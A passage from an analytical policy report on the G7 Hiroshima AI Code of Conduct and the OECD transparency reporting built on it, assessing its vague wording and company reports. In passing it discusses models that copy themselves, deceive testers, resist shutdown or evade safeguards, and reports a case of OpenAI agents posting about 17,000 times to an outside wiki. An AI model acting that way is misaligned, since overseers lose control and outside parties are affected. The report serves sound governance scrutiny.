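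Action 8 covers safety research, but its example priorities mostly concern democratic values, children, privacy, bias and disinformation. Interpretability research (finding out how a model arrives at its outputs) appears under Action 1 instead. Action 9 could even discourage caution, since a developer might cite it as a reason to finish a powerful medical model sooner.

### Action 1: testing

Action 1 is the longest of the 11 and the most important for frontier AI. Developers should combine several testing methods, such as red teaming, and use both their own staff and independent outside testers. They should test in secure environments and at several checkpoints, particularly before release, and then reduce the risks they find. They should also keep records of the datasets, processes and decisions behind a system, and regularly update its technical documentation.

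The request for independent testing goes well beyond the OECD Principles, which do not call for developers to do any testing. But the G7 did not define "independent", so a contractor that the developer chooses and pays might qualify. The Code also does not specify how much access outside testers should get, how long they should have, or whether they may publish their findings.

The G7 then listed seven kinds of risk for developers to consider when they design tests:

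- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- offensive cyber capabilities
- risks to health and safety, including from models that use tools, control physical systems or interfere with critical infrastructure
- models that copy themselves or train other models
- harm to individuals and communities, such as discrimination and breaches of privacy law
- threats to democratic values and human rights, such as disinformation
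- an event that sets off a chain reaction

The G7 is concerned that AI could "lower barriers to entry" for developing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, including for groups other than states. This implies comparing what someone could do with the model to what they could do without it. A model that recites textbook chemistry adds little, while one that can correct a novice's failed experiments might add a lot. However, the Code does not prescribe this comparison or any other test, or specify how much help is too much.

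The item on self-replication comes closest to addressing the fear that people could lose control of an AI system. A model that copied itself onto outside computers could keep running after its developer tried to shut it down. The same item covers models that train other models. This part is harder to interpret because developers often use one model to help train another, and the G7 did not explain when this becomes dangerous. The list does not mention models that deceive their testers or resist being shut down, but the G7 calls its list of actions "non-exhaustive", so a developer could reasonably test for both.

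The chain-reaction item covers effects that could reach "up to an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community". A failure that spread from one AI-controlled power station across a city's electricity grid would clearly fit. The wording is odd because "up to" makes the city look like an upper limit, and a pandemic or a worldwide cyberattack would be far larger. Developers presumably are not meant to ignore anything worse, and a pandemic that began with an engineered virus would come under biological risks anyway.

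### Action 2: monitoring after release

Under Action 2, developers should keep watching for vulnerabilities, incidents, new risks and misuse after release, and take "appropriate action". The G7 encourages them to consider helping users and outside researchers find and report problems, for instance by offering bounties or prizes. It also encourages them to document reported incidents.

"Appropriate action" could mean correcting a fault, blocking a user or taking the model offline. The Code offers no guidance on how serious a problem has to be before a developer should take any of these steps. Action 2 works best where the developer runs the model on its own servers and can see how customers use it. If people download the model and run it themselves, the developer may learn about misuse only from news reports.

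### Actions 3 and 4: telling the public and telling each other

Under Action 3, developers should publish a transparency report for every significant new release of an advanced AI system. The suggested contents include details of safety and security evaluations, limitations that affect how people should use the system, and an assessment of its risks to society. The report should be clear enough for users to interpret the system's output.

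The G7 also suggested that developers publish the results of red teaming they conduct to judge a model's "fitness for moving beyond the development stage". This is the closest the Code comes to addressing the decision to release a model, but it sets no standard of fitness and no deadline for the report, so a developer could publish it some time after the model. Action 3 also applies only to releases, so it doesn't call for a public report on a model that a company keeps for internal use, even if that model is the company's most capable or is dangerous.

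Action 4 covers sharing information with other developers, governments, civil society and academia. Its heading refers to "reporting of incidents", but the text below doesn't use the word "incident" again. It lists evaluation reports, security and safety risks, dangerous capabilities, and attempts by "AI actors" to get around safeguards. Since AI actors are people or organisations, the last item covers human attackers. If a model itself tried to get around its safeguards, the developer would have to treat that as a dangerous "unintended" capability, which is a reasonable but not obvious reading.

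Under Action 4, developers should share information with public authorities "as appropriate", protecting intellectual property when they do so, and set up or join mechanisms for agreeing on common safety standards and practices. The Code does not specify which authority should receive a report, how soon, or how serious an event must be to warrant one. A developer could therefore plausibly claim to be working towards Action 4 if it told a few competitors about a near miss months later and in general terms.

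### Action 6: protecting the model

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's monitoring and can often remove its safeguards through further training. The safeguards in the other actions are therefore much less effective if a developer cannot keep the weights secure.

Under Action 6, developers should store and work with model weights in "an appropriately secure environment with limited access". They should assess cybersecurity risks, manage vulnerabilities and regularly review their defences. They should also have a robust programme for detecting insider threats, consistent with how they protect their most valuable trade secrets.

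That comparison with trade secrets is one of the few benchmarks in the Code, and it is somewhat demanding because companies usually guard such secrets carefully. But it depends on what each company already does, so a company with lax security can meet it without improving. The G7 also did not specify which attackers a developer should be able to stop, though keeping out an employee is much easier than keeping out a foreign intelligence agency.

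Action 6 does not rule out open-weight models. The G7 wanted to reduce the risk of "unsanctioned release", which means a release the developer did not choose to make. The term does not cover a company's decision to publish its own weights.

### How strong the wording is

The Code creates no legal duties, but some of its verbs express a firmer expectation than others. "Must" appears once and applies to states, which have to respect international human rights law. For developers, the strongest verb is "commit", which appears in Actions 1 and 8. Action 6 also includes "a commitment" to manage vulnerabilities and review security measures regularly. This is strange language for governments to use on behalf of companies, and it may echo the voluntary commitments that leading US companies made to the White House in July 2023.

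A request that uses the verb "commit" can still be weak. In Action 1, "organizations commit to devote attention to the following risks as appropriate". A developer could devote attention to biological risks by holding a meeting about them. The request for internal and external testing does not use "commit", but it is more demanding because an outsider can check whether the tests took place.

Most of the Code uses "should", including for transparency reports and the storage of weights. "Encouraged" is weaker, and Action 2 weakens it further by having developers "encouraged to consider, for example" helping outsiders find flaws. The verbs are a poor guide to priority. Under Action 11, the G7 only encourages developers to respect copyright, and it uses "should" for complying with the law, which is already mandatory.

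The Code's qualifiers matter at least as much as its verbs. Phrases like "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" appear about 16 times in the 11 actions, and they let a developer decide whether a request applies to it at all. Among the five main safety actions, only Action 6, which covers security, has no such qualifier. It does use the adjective "appropriate", for instance about access controls, but there the word affects how good the security should be, not whether the developer should have it. On wording alone, the protection of model weights is probably the Code's firmest safety request.

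The qualifiers are defensible because the Code is open to universities and small companies as well as the largest AI laboratories, and a start-up with a translation model does not need to test it for biological weapons risks. The G7 also asked for measures "commensurate to the risks", which should mean that the most capable models get the most scrutiny. But the developer assesses the risk, so a company that underestimates how dangerous its model is will also conclude that it needs fewer precautions.

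### An example: releasing a model that finds software flaws

Suppose a developer has trained a model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software and write programs that exploit them. Software companies could use the model to repair their products, but criminals could use it to break into those products. The developer must decide whether to release the model.

The developer should already have tested for this danger under Action 1, because offensive cyber capabilities are on the list of risks. It should have used both outside testers and its own staff. A secure testing environment is especially important here, since a model that can exploit software may be able to exploit the software that contains it. The developer should then reduce the risks that the tests revealed, for example by training the model to refuse suspicious requests or by offering it only to vetted security teams. The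 G7 left the choice of measures to the developer, along with the choice of tests and testers.

Under Action 6, the developer should protect its model's weights, because someone who stole them could use the model against any target without the developer noticing. The developer decides how much protection is enough.

Action 3 calls for developers to publish a report, and the suggested contents include details of the evaluations and the red-teaming results. A detailed account of what the model can break into would help customers judge the risk but could also help attackers choose targets, a problem the Code does not address. Developers can choose how much to publish, because the G7 offered the contents as examples.

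Action 4 suggests warning other developers and public authorities about the capability. It would also be sensible to tell the makers of the affected software about the flaws and give them time to release fixes before the model comes out. These companies would come under "industry" in the heading of Action 4, but the Code does not ask the developer to wait for them or to notify a government in advance. Action 2 also calls for the developer to watch for misuse after release. It could do this reasonably well if customers reach the model through its own servers, but hardly at all if it publishes the weights.

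A developer could do all of this and still not know whether to release the model, because two passages in the Code support different answers. In the introduction, the G7 wrote that organisations should not deploy advanced AI in ways that "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". A model that writes working attacks seems to pose such a risk. But under Action 1, the G7 noted that offensive cyber capabilities could have useful defensive applications and "might be appropriate to include in a system". The G7 gave no such counterargument for the other six risks. The developer could also argue that giving the model only to vetted customers changes how it deploys the model, and so avoids the substantial risk.

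Whether to release a model depends on facts that the G7 could not have known in 2023, such as whether defenders can repair flaws faster than attackers find them, and whether a rival is about to release a similar model anyway. But the G7 could have required developers to estimate these things, specified a level of risk that rules out release, or given the decision to someone other than the developer, and it did none of these. Two developers could therefore get the same test results on identical models, make opposite decisions about release, and both claim to have followed the Code.

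### The case for a more specific Code

Habuka and Socol de la Osa think the Code is useful because soft law can still influence companies that expect regulation, serve as a reference in private contracts and affect how courts decide who is liable for harm. But they say its "lack of specificity currently limits its practical utility", and they propose a more detailed second version.

They would begin with definitions. They mention several criteria for which systems count as "advanced", including the amount of computation, dataset size and quality, and the kinds of input and output a model handles. They also suggest a glossary so that regulators in different countries use terms the same way. These definitions would help with frontier AI, because a company can currently avoid the whole Code by deciding that its model is not advanced enough.

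Habuka and Socol de la Osa's proposals on risk are less convincing for frontier safety. They want the Code to include a fuller list of typical risks, such as false outputs, deepfakes, copyright infringement, job losses, environmental damage and bias. These are real harms, but the Code already covers several of them, and a longer list would not help the developer in the example above. Sorting systems by their potential for harm would be more useful. Habuka and Socol de la Osa suggest borrowing from the EU's AI Act, which has a category for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They would also use existing standards for managing AI risks and information security, so that the G7 would not have to write its own.

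The 2024 article also calls for standard formats for transparency reports and for sharing information about incidents. The OECD has since partly met both requests through the questionnaire built on the Code and its proposed form for incident reports, neither of which required a change to the Code.

The most ambitious proposal is to certify high-risk advanced systems, assessing them before they reach the market and auditing them repeatedly afterwards. In the release example, someone other than the developer would then check the model. But the G7 would still have to agree on how much risk is acceptable, so that certifiers know what counts as a pass, and find an organisation to issue the certificates.

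Some of the other ideas would need national legislation. Habuka and Socol de la Osa suggest that G7 members discuss shifting the burden of proof, so that people harmed by a complicated AI system could get compensation more easily, without having to show how it caused the damage. They would also like the Code to cover governments' own use of AI and the companies and people who deploy or use advanced systems.

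The Code partly answers these criticisms. The G7 asked developers to follow it while governments work on "more enduring and/or detailed" rules, and accepted that jurisdictions would apply it in their own ways. On this view, the Code was a stopgap until governments supplied the detail. That was a fair defence in October 2023, when the G7 was working quickly and its members disagreed about how much to regulate. A text with numerical limits and compulsory audits might have taken years to negotiate.

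Defending the Code as a stopgap gets harder the longer it stays in place, and in a country that never writes detailed rules for frontier AI, nothing will replace it. CAIDP made a similar point in June 2025, when it told G7 leaders that voluntary commitments would not provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights. It urged them to turn the Hiroshima principles into enforceable policies and to adopt red lines, including an obligation to terminate AI systems that evade human control. The Code does not list shutting a system down among its actions.

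### Whether the "living document" has changed

When the G7 leaders issued the Code, they promised to review and update it "as necessary" to keep up with the technology (G7, 2023). They did not set a date or give anyone the task. As of early December 2026, there is no sign that the G7 has revised it.

The official record suggests that the Code has not been revised since 2023. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications presents the 2023 text on its website, along with the promise to update it. In November 2026, the OECD linked to the same text when it described how its questionnaire covers the Code's 11 actions. The G7 (2026) digital ministers, who met in Paris in May, commended the revised questionnaire but did not mention any change to the Code. The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) adopted an action plan in March that includes workshops, information sharing and studies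 of how the process fits with other frameworks, but not a revision of the Code. The item closest to frontier safety is a workshop on modelling large-scale risks from frontier AI, which SaferAI, a European non-profit, offered to hold.

Governments and the OECD have instead updated the material around the Code. The OECD changed its questionnaire in 2026, partly to reflect the growing use of AI agents. The Code never mentions agents, although Action 1 refers to "tool use" and "system interaction". Updating the surrounding material is probably easier than reopening a text that G7 leaders issued together, and it keeps companies' reports on the same 11 actions from year to year. But a developer who reads only the Code will get a 2023 view of the risks.

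The gap was visible in October 2026, when G7 digital ministers met online to discuss frontier AI. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, describes the statement that the French chair issued afterwards. The statement refers to unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control, a danger that the Code covers only indirectly, through its item on self-replication. It also says the ministers discussed measures that developers could take to identify, evaluate and mitigate risks at every stage, before and after release. This description almost exactly matches the heading of Action 1, which the G7 had asked developers to follow three years earlier.

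## How company reporting works and what the published reports contain

The G7 has not changed the text of the Code since 2023, but the OECD has produced two versions of a questionnaire based on it, called the Reporting Framework. By the end of November 2026 the OECD had published 60 completed reports, 25 under version 1.0 and 35 under version 2.0. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have reported twice, while Meta and xAI have never reported. Reporting is voluntary, and each report is the organisation's own account of itself.

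### From the pilot to version 1.0

After the G7's request at Trento in March 2024, the OECD drafted a questionnaire with G7 officials and outside experts, and tested it from 9 July to 6 September. The 20 organisations in the pilot came from ten countries, which the UK government lists as Canada, Denmark, Germany, Israel, Japan, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, the UK and the US. No organisation from Italy took part, although Italy held the G7 presidency and had made the project one of its priorities. The participants included developers of advanced AI, universities, and firms that audit AI systems.

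The pilot form, the OECD's *Reporting Framework for the International Code of Conduct*, followed the Code action by action, with each action's text above the related questions. Respondents had to explain how they identify "the risks referenced in Action 1", which include weapons development, offensive hacking and models that copy themselves. The OECD also asked which metrics they used in quantitative evaluations, what limits those evaluations had, and when in a system's lifecycle they ran them. The OECD used the answers only to improve the form.

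Version 1.0 of the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* is a questionnaire with 39 questions in seven sections. Most sections cover several of the Code's actions.

| Section | Questions | Actions in the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | 1, 4, 6, 10 |
| Risk management and information security | 8 | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 |
| Transparency reporting on advanced AI systems | 5 | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 |
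| Organisational governance, incident management and transparency | 8 | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 |
| Content authentication and provenance (showing where content came from) | 2 | 7, 10 |
| Research and investment in safety and societal risks | 4 | 1, 7, 8 |
| Advancing human and global interests | 4 | 9 |

Version 1.0 was worse for frontier safety than the pilot. None of its 39 questions mentions biological or chemical weapons, offensive hacking or self-replication. The OECD asked how an organisation defines and classifies "different types of risks related to AI, such as unreasonable risks", so a company could complete the form without revealing whether it tests for biological risks. The OECD also dropped the question about when developers run their evaluations. It cut the questions about metrics to one sentence, in an item that also covers channels for reporting incidents and rewards for people who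 use them, so a company could answer at length without discussing metrics.

Some of the questions are still fairly demanding. The OECD asked how organisations limit access to unreleased model weights, how often they review their security, and whether they have a programme for detecting insider threats. It also asked which kinds of safety information they publish, including the results of red teaming.

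The shorter form was partly deliberate. After the pilot, the G7 wanted the OECD to compare the draft with existing reporting schemes and cut duplication, which makes sense if the aim is to get companies to fill in a voluntary form. The OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process* lists 17 participants in a task force that informed the framework's development, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The companies' involvement probably made the questions easier to answer, and may also have made them less probing.

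### What the OECD does with a report

Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) studied the first round of reporting in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, written for the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group. They explain that organisations could report if they developed or deployed advanced AI systems. The OECD defined "advanced" so broadly for this purpose that almost any AI system would qualify. The organisations that have reported include OpenAI and Fayston Preparatory School, a South Korean school that has now reported twice.

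To report, an organisation must also be based in an OECD country, a GPAI member country or a country that adheres to the OECD Recommendation. China is in none of these groups, so the absence of DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese developers does not show whether they would be willing to report.

An organisation fills in the form online. Under version 1.0, it also ticked a box to confirm that its answers were accurate to the best of its knowledge. The OECD then publishes the answers in full under the organisation's name. It "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" them first, and the organisation alone is responsible for their content.

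Because everything in a report becomes public, organisations must leave out confidential, proprietary and otherwise sensitive information. The reports are therefore likely to be least informative about the most dangerous findings, which is a serious limitation for frontier safety. If a developer discovered that its new model could guide a novice through a dangerous step in making a pathogen, for example, the details would matter a great deal to a government. But the developer would have good reasons not to publish them, and the framework has no private annex for them.

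Organisations that take part can receive recognition under a "HAIP Brand" (HAIP is short for Hiroshima AI Process), but a company's place on the list shows only that it completed the form. The OECD warns that this recognition does not endorse their practices or certify that they comply with the Code, and that taking part does not amount to compliance with any other framework.

A company is more likely to write something true but vague, or to leave out whatever would look bad, than to lie. Lying in a signed public document would risk embarrassment, and perhaps legal trouble under national laws against misleading customers or investors. Lawyers at a large company would probably read the answers with those risks in mind before the company submitted them.

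### What changed in version 2.0

The OECD (2026) tested version 2.0 with organisations from seven countries before launching it in May. The new form separates model developers, application developers and deployers, so that each can focus on the questions relevant to its role. It also links to an OECD catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, where organisations can point to the tools they use or add new ones.

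The seven themes have stayed the same, but several questions now combine tick boxes with space for a written explanation. The 2024 pilot also used multiple-choice questions, including one on testing methods, but version 1.0 dropped nearly all of them. In a November 2026 post, the OECD says the new format lets readers see how many organisations report a practice and how they carry it out.

Tick boxes make responses easier to count, but they can make very different practices look alike. A start-up whose staff spend an afternoon trying to trick a chatbot can tick the same box for red teaming as a developer that hires specialists for months. Readers have to rely on the written explanation to tell the two apart, and its usefulness depends on how much the company chooses to write.

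The OECD also added questions about the risks of AI agents and the controls organisations apply to them. Version 1.0 did not mention agents. The new questions are probably the most useful change for frontier safety, because agents can take actions that a chatbot cannot, such as running commands on another company's computers.

Organisations can submit reports at any time, and the OECD invites them to update their reports every year. It set a deadline of 1 September 2026 for reports to be included in its next analysis, but by November it had extended the deadline to 15 January 2027.

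### What the 2025 reports contain

The analyses of the first round cover different numbers of reports because new ones kept arriving. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* announced the first 19 in spring 2025. OECD staff analysed 20, and Bogen and colleagues read 24. Infosys, an Indian IT company, filed the 25th in late December.

*How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025), an OECD staff analysis, goes through the 20 reports theme by theme and describes common practices. The OECD's summary of the results, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, gives ten findings. Those on frontier risk are encouraging on the surface. Developers of highly capable models reported using capability thresholds, and larger technology companies paid more attention to society-wide risks and had more advanced evaluation methods. Many organisations used red teaming or AI-assisted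 testing, and some released systems gradually. A few were looking into the security problems that artificial general intelligence might bring.

The finding on thresholds is weak evidence that the Code changed anything, because the thresholds come from companies' own frontier safety frameworks and the G7 never asked for them. The questionnaire is useful here for collecting information about what companies already do.

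Other findings show where practice was limited. Most organisations told people in some way that they were dealing with AI, but few had adopted watermarks or other technical ways to mark AI-generated content, and the larger companies were still piloting them. Companies that sell to consumers published documents about their models, while those that sell to other businesses mostly disclosed information through contracts, which outsiders cannot read. Organisations commonly worked with governments and academics, but less often with civil society.

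The OECD claimed more than this evidence supports in its press release (OECD (2025)), which opened by saying that leading developers "are taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure" and described their methods as "increasingly sophisticated". The analysis could establish that the companies reported such steps, but not whether their systems had become more secure. It also could not show a trend, because there was no earlier round of reports to compare with.

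Bogen and colleagues focused more on how organisations had answered. They read all 24 reports and the existing analyses, and conducted a survey and interviews about what people thought of the process. The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Eighteen came from large organisations, three from medium-sized ones and three from firms with fewer than ten employees.

The organisations had different ideas of what they were supposed to describe. Thirteen wrote about company-wide practices, ten mixed these with information about particular models, and one concentrated on specific models. Eight wrote mainly as developers, six wrote mainly as deployers, and the other ten took a mixed or different approach. Several marked multiple questions as not applicable. About a third relied on references to their own earlier answers, and a third linked extensively to other documents.

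Bogen and colleagues conclude that this flexibility let very different organisations take part but made their reports hard to compare. The problem is worse for frontier AI than for most other subjects. Readers cannot tell from a company-wide description of testing which tests the developer ran on its newest model, how long they took or what the results were. Two companies can both report that they test for dangerous capabilities even if one tests every major model and the other has tested only one.

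A report's length doesn't indicate its quality either. In Bogen and colleagues' table of reports, Microsoft's has 60 pages, OpenAI's 30, Google's 28, Amazon's 23 and Anthropic's 10. MGOIT, a Romanian firm with fewer than ten employees, wrote 22 pages, more than twice as many as Anthropic. Anthropic's report is shorter mainly because the company put its answers elsewhere.

### OpenAI's answers on thresholds

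OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is worth examining closely because OpenAI answered most of the questions in its own words. To explain how it classifies risks, OpenAI referred to its frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. Under this framework, if a model reaches "High" capability in one of the risk categories, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks before deploying it. If the model reaches "Critical", the safeguards must be in place before OpenAI develops it further.

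Readers can check a fair amount of this. OpenAI publishes the Preparedness Framework, so anyone can see whether it contains these rules. It also publishes system cards, which describe a model's capabilities, limitations and safety tests. Outsiders would notice if OpenAI released a major model without a card, or with one that omitted tests for biological risks.

However, readers cannot check whether the safeguards were good enough, because "sufficiently" has no numerical threshold and OpenAI decides what it means. According to the report, a group of senior company leaders reviews safety evaluations before major launches and makes recommendations to management, and a board committee oversees risk decisions. The report does not disclose how often the group has advised against a launch or how management responded.

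The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) suggests that this omission matters. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, uses the index to grade nine leading AI companies on their safety practices. The index recommends that OpenAI make its thresholds measurable and remove its leadership's power to override the internal safety group. OpenAI's G7 report does not explain that management has the final decision, though someone who read only that report might guess it from the word "recommendations".

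OpenAI then described a second system, in which it sorts risks of all kinds into acceptable ones, ones it needs to mitigate, and unacceptable ones. It compares the risks with "defined risk thresholds" but does not give the thresholds, so outsiders cannot check this part of the answer. It is also hard to tell how the two systems relate, for instance whether a "High" model whose safeguards fell short would automatically count as an unacceptable risk.

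The answers on outside testing are better. Before launching its GPT-4o model, OpenAI worked with more than 100 external testers who together spoke 45 languages and had backgrounds in 29 countries. Some had access to versions of the model over several months. OpenAI also named METR and Apollo, two independent groups that test models for dangerous behaviour, and linked to a system card describing their work on its o1 model. These claims are more credible than a general statement about rigorous testing because the named groups could object in public if OpenAI misrepresented them. Still, the number of testers indicates how much effort went into testing, but not how many dangerous behaviours the testers missed.

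### OpenAI's answers on incidents

The OECD asked several questions about incidents. OpenAI replied that it logs significant ones, investigates their causes and records the lessons. It uses some of these records as evidence in security audits, so auditors may see them, but the public does not.

OpenAI's answers leave it wide discretion over when to tell others about incidents. The company says it shares information about incidents "when appropriate", makes disclosures required by law, and "occasionally" publishes blog posts. It also mentions public disclosures for incidents "with broader impact" but doesn't define the phrase. The answers don't give the number of incidents or describe any particular one, so readers can't tell from the report whether the company had no incidents or had dozens that it didn't disclose.

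A case in September 2026 showed that these answers had committed OpenAI to little. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged it had not publicly disclosed that its agents had written to outside websites. Researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective had found roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers, and had reconstructed deleted pages from its edit history. OpenAI then promised a framework for reporting misalignment incidents found during training, evaluation or deployment, according to Fortune (2026).

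OpenAI's silence about the wiki did not contradict its 2025 report, since the company could argue that disclosure had not seemed appropriate or that the impact was limited. But almost any decision about disclosure would have been consistent with the report's answers. It would be more useful to ask companies how many incidents exceeded a stated level of severity and how many of those they disclosed. A company could still misreport the figures, but outsiders who discovered an undisclosed incident could compare it with them.

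### Anthropic's answers by reference

Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is only ten pages long because more than 30 of its 39 answers do little more than refer the reader to Anthropic's website. For example, the answer on how the company classifies risks is a single sentence naming a section of its "Transparency Hub". The few fuller answers cover subjects such as staff training and the company's legal form.

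This approach saves Anthropic from writing the same thing for every voluntary scheme it joins, and its website may well contain more detail than a questionnaire would. But the approach largely defeats the purpose of a common form, because anyone comparing Anthropic with Google has to find the relevant passages and match them to the questions.

It also means that the answers can change after Anthropic files them. Anthropic's page on voluntary commitments in the hub now describes a compliance framework for SB 53, a frontier AI law that California adopted months after the report. A reader who follows the reference today will therefore find different text from what was there in April 2025.

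Changes to a cited page can also affect the substance of a report. Anthropic's report repeatedly referred to its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's frontier safety framework. According to the Future of Life Institute, a new version in February 2026 replaced binding commitments, including one on when to consider a pause, with recommendations for the whole industry that Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. The G7 report gives only the policy's name, so it does not preserve the older wording. The OECD could fix this fairly easily by saving a dated copy of each page that an organisation cites.

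### Agents in the version 2.0 reports

The OECD has so far based its analysis of version 2.0 on 31 reports. Organisations submitted them between June and September 2026, and the OECD published them together on 2 October. The OECD counts 26 organisations that build or deploy agents in its post on the subject. Some have a handful of agents for internal research, and others include agent features in thousands of product releases. The uses include customer service, legal research, healthcare and online marketplaces.

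| What the organisations report | Number of the 26 |
|---|---|
| Specific practices for identifying the risks of agents | 20 |
| How they cover agents in risk management over a system's lifecycle | 16 |
| Risk assessments of the whole system around the model | 8 |

The lowest figure is probably the most important for safety, because an agent's danger depends on what it can reach as well as on the model inside it. A model that may be harmless when it can only read a calendar could delete a company's records if it had a password to the company's servers. The eight organisations look at the agent's tools, its data and memory, the systems it connects to, the work it supports and its wider environment. One of them is a tiny firm that checks each AI tool for "what it could do without human action", so such an assessment doesn't require a large safety team.

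The other 18 may assess the whole system without mentioning it, and the OECD can count only what is in the reports. Companies may also do less than they report, since an assessment is easier to describe than to do well. These numbers are therefore a rough guide to which practices organisations consider worth reporting.

The counts also give every organisation equal weight, so a legal-technology start-up that deploys somebody else's model counts as much as OpenAI. We would learn nothing about frontier developers from the eight whole-system assessments if they all came from small deployers, but the figure would be much more reassuring if several came from the largest laboratories. For frontier safety, a side-by-side comparison of the four or five leading developers' answers would be more useful, now that the form has the same questions about agents for all of them.

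### Which frontier developers have reported

There is no official list of frontier developers, so the table below starts with the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index. It adds Amazon, Microsoft and the Canadian company Cohere, which also develop large general-purpose models. The table covers reports that the OECD had published by 30 November 2026.

| Developer | Version 1.0 (2025) | Version 2.0 (2026) |
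|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Very probably |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Not yet, but pledged to |
| Cohere | No | Yes |
| Mistral AI | No | Not yet, but pledged to |
| Meta | No | No |
| xAI | No | No |
| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai (China) | No | No |

Google's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) covers the whole company, so there is no separate report from Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory.

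Meta and Mistral are the most surprising absences, because both were on the task force that helped develop the questionnaire. Mistral has since pledged to report, but Meta was not among the companies the OECD named as pledging in May 2026.

The pattern of participation suggests that the reports give too favourable a picture of the industry. Of the companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (through Google) have reported, and they received the three highest grades, though only C+, C and C. Meta got a D+, and xAI and Mistral both failed. Participation in the G7 reporting is one of the index's 37 indicators, but a single indicator could not account for differences that large. The likelier explanation is that a company with a published safety framework and people to maintain it can fill in the form easily, while a company without them would have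 to reveal that it lacks them.

Because companies choose whether to report, it is hard to use the reports to estimate how common a safety practice is. Even if every frontier developer that reports has capability thresholds, those that don't report may not. The reports are better evidence about the companies that wrote them, though they include only what each company chose to describe.

### Returning companies and unmet pledges

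Of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025, 16 were in the October 2026 batch, counting Google. The nine that had not returned by the end of November include Amazon, the Japanese technology group SoftBank and the Israeli model developer AI21 Labs. The OECD invites participants to update their reports every year but doesn't penalise those that don't, so keeping about two-thirds of them is a decent result. The repeat reports also allow some comparison over time, although the change of format makes it harder to tell whether a company changed its practices or just answered a different question.

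The other 15 organisations in the batch were new, and more than half of them were French. France supplied nine reports in October 2026, more than any other country, and none in 2025, when Japan and the United States supplied 16 of the 25. France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and the OECD launched version 2.0 at an event in Paris, so recruitment by the host country probably affects who reports. The United Kingdom and Italy still have no entries of their own.

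The OECD's list of organisations that pledged at the May launch appears to contain 56 names, counting Google. About 21 of them, or a little under 40 per cent, had reports in the October batch. Comparing all 31 reports published in October with the more than 50 pledges wrongly suggests a share well over half, because many of the organisations that reported had never pledged. None of the four organisations whose reports appeared in November was on the list.

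The companies that pledged to report but have not done so include Amazon, Mistral, SoftBank and the French consultancy Capgemini. They haven't broken their pledge yet, because it had no binding deadline and they can still be included in the OECD's next analysis if they report by 15 January 2027. Of the 35 organisations that had reported under version 2.0 by the end of November, about 14 were not on the list of pledgers, including Anthropic and the Japanese companies Hitachi and NTT.

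## What participants and outside experts say about the reporting

The published reports don't show why a company took part or how its staff decided what to leave out. In 2025, two groups of researchers, one in Japan and the other working for American and European think tanks, asked the people involved. Their studies are small and mostly record opinions about the questionnaire. Neither group studied whether companies that submit reports handle dangerous models better than companies that don't.

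### Who the researchers asked

For *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (2025), Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi interviewed 11 of the first 19 organisations to report. They held the interviews online in April and May 2025, for 30 to 45 minutes per company, usually with the one or two people who had drafted the answers. In a few cases they spoke only to someone at a company's Japanese branch, who may have known little about how headquarters tests its models. The interviewees spoke as individuals, and the researchers promised them anonymity.

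The 11 participants were all seven Japanese companies that had reported by then, plus Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. All were based in Japan or the United States and had at least 250 employees. Anthropic did not take part in time for the paper, though in their July slides, *Transparency and Integrity in HAIP Reporting Framework*, Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025) thank it for its help with the interviews. The findings therefore mostly describe large Japanese companies, few of which build frontier models.

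On 3 June 2025 the researchers presented their results at the University of Tokyo. Most of the interviewees attended, as did officials from two Japanese government bodies. Yoichi Iida, a driving force behind the Hiroshima Process at the communications ministry, opened the meeting. The rules barred attendees from revealing who had said what, but a company that thought the reporting pointless would still have found it awkward to say so there. Ema also has a post at Japan's AI Safety Institute, a government body, and has since led work on a handbook to help more companies report. For these reasons, the study's criticisms are more credible than its praise.

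Bogen and colleagues consulted a wider range of people. Their survey drew 110 responses, including some from people who had never heard of the framework and from organisations that knew of it but had not reported. They recruited a convenience sample through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels. Researchers were the largest group among respondents who gave an affiliation. The team also interviewed people who had helped design the framework, civil society representatives and staff at major developers and deployers, but the report does not give the number of interviews. The report merges the survey, the interviews and the team's own reading of the company reports, so it is often hard to tell how many people held a particular view.

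Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all reported in 2025, give Brookings unrestricted funding, and one of the report's authors had moved to Amazon Web Services by the time it was published. There is little sign that this softened the findings. Bogen and colleagues make an observation unflattering to these donors, that the developers under the most public scrutiny, which have the most resources to answer in detail, may give less detail than others and send readers to documents they curate themselves.

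### Whom companies write for

Ema and colleagues found that companies had five different audiences in mind.

| Audience | What companies hope to gain |
|---|---|
| International bodies, such as the OECD and G7 partners | Visibility, and a way to show they are in line with international norms |
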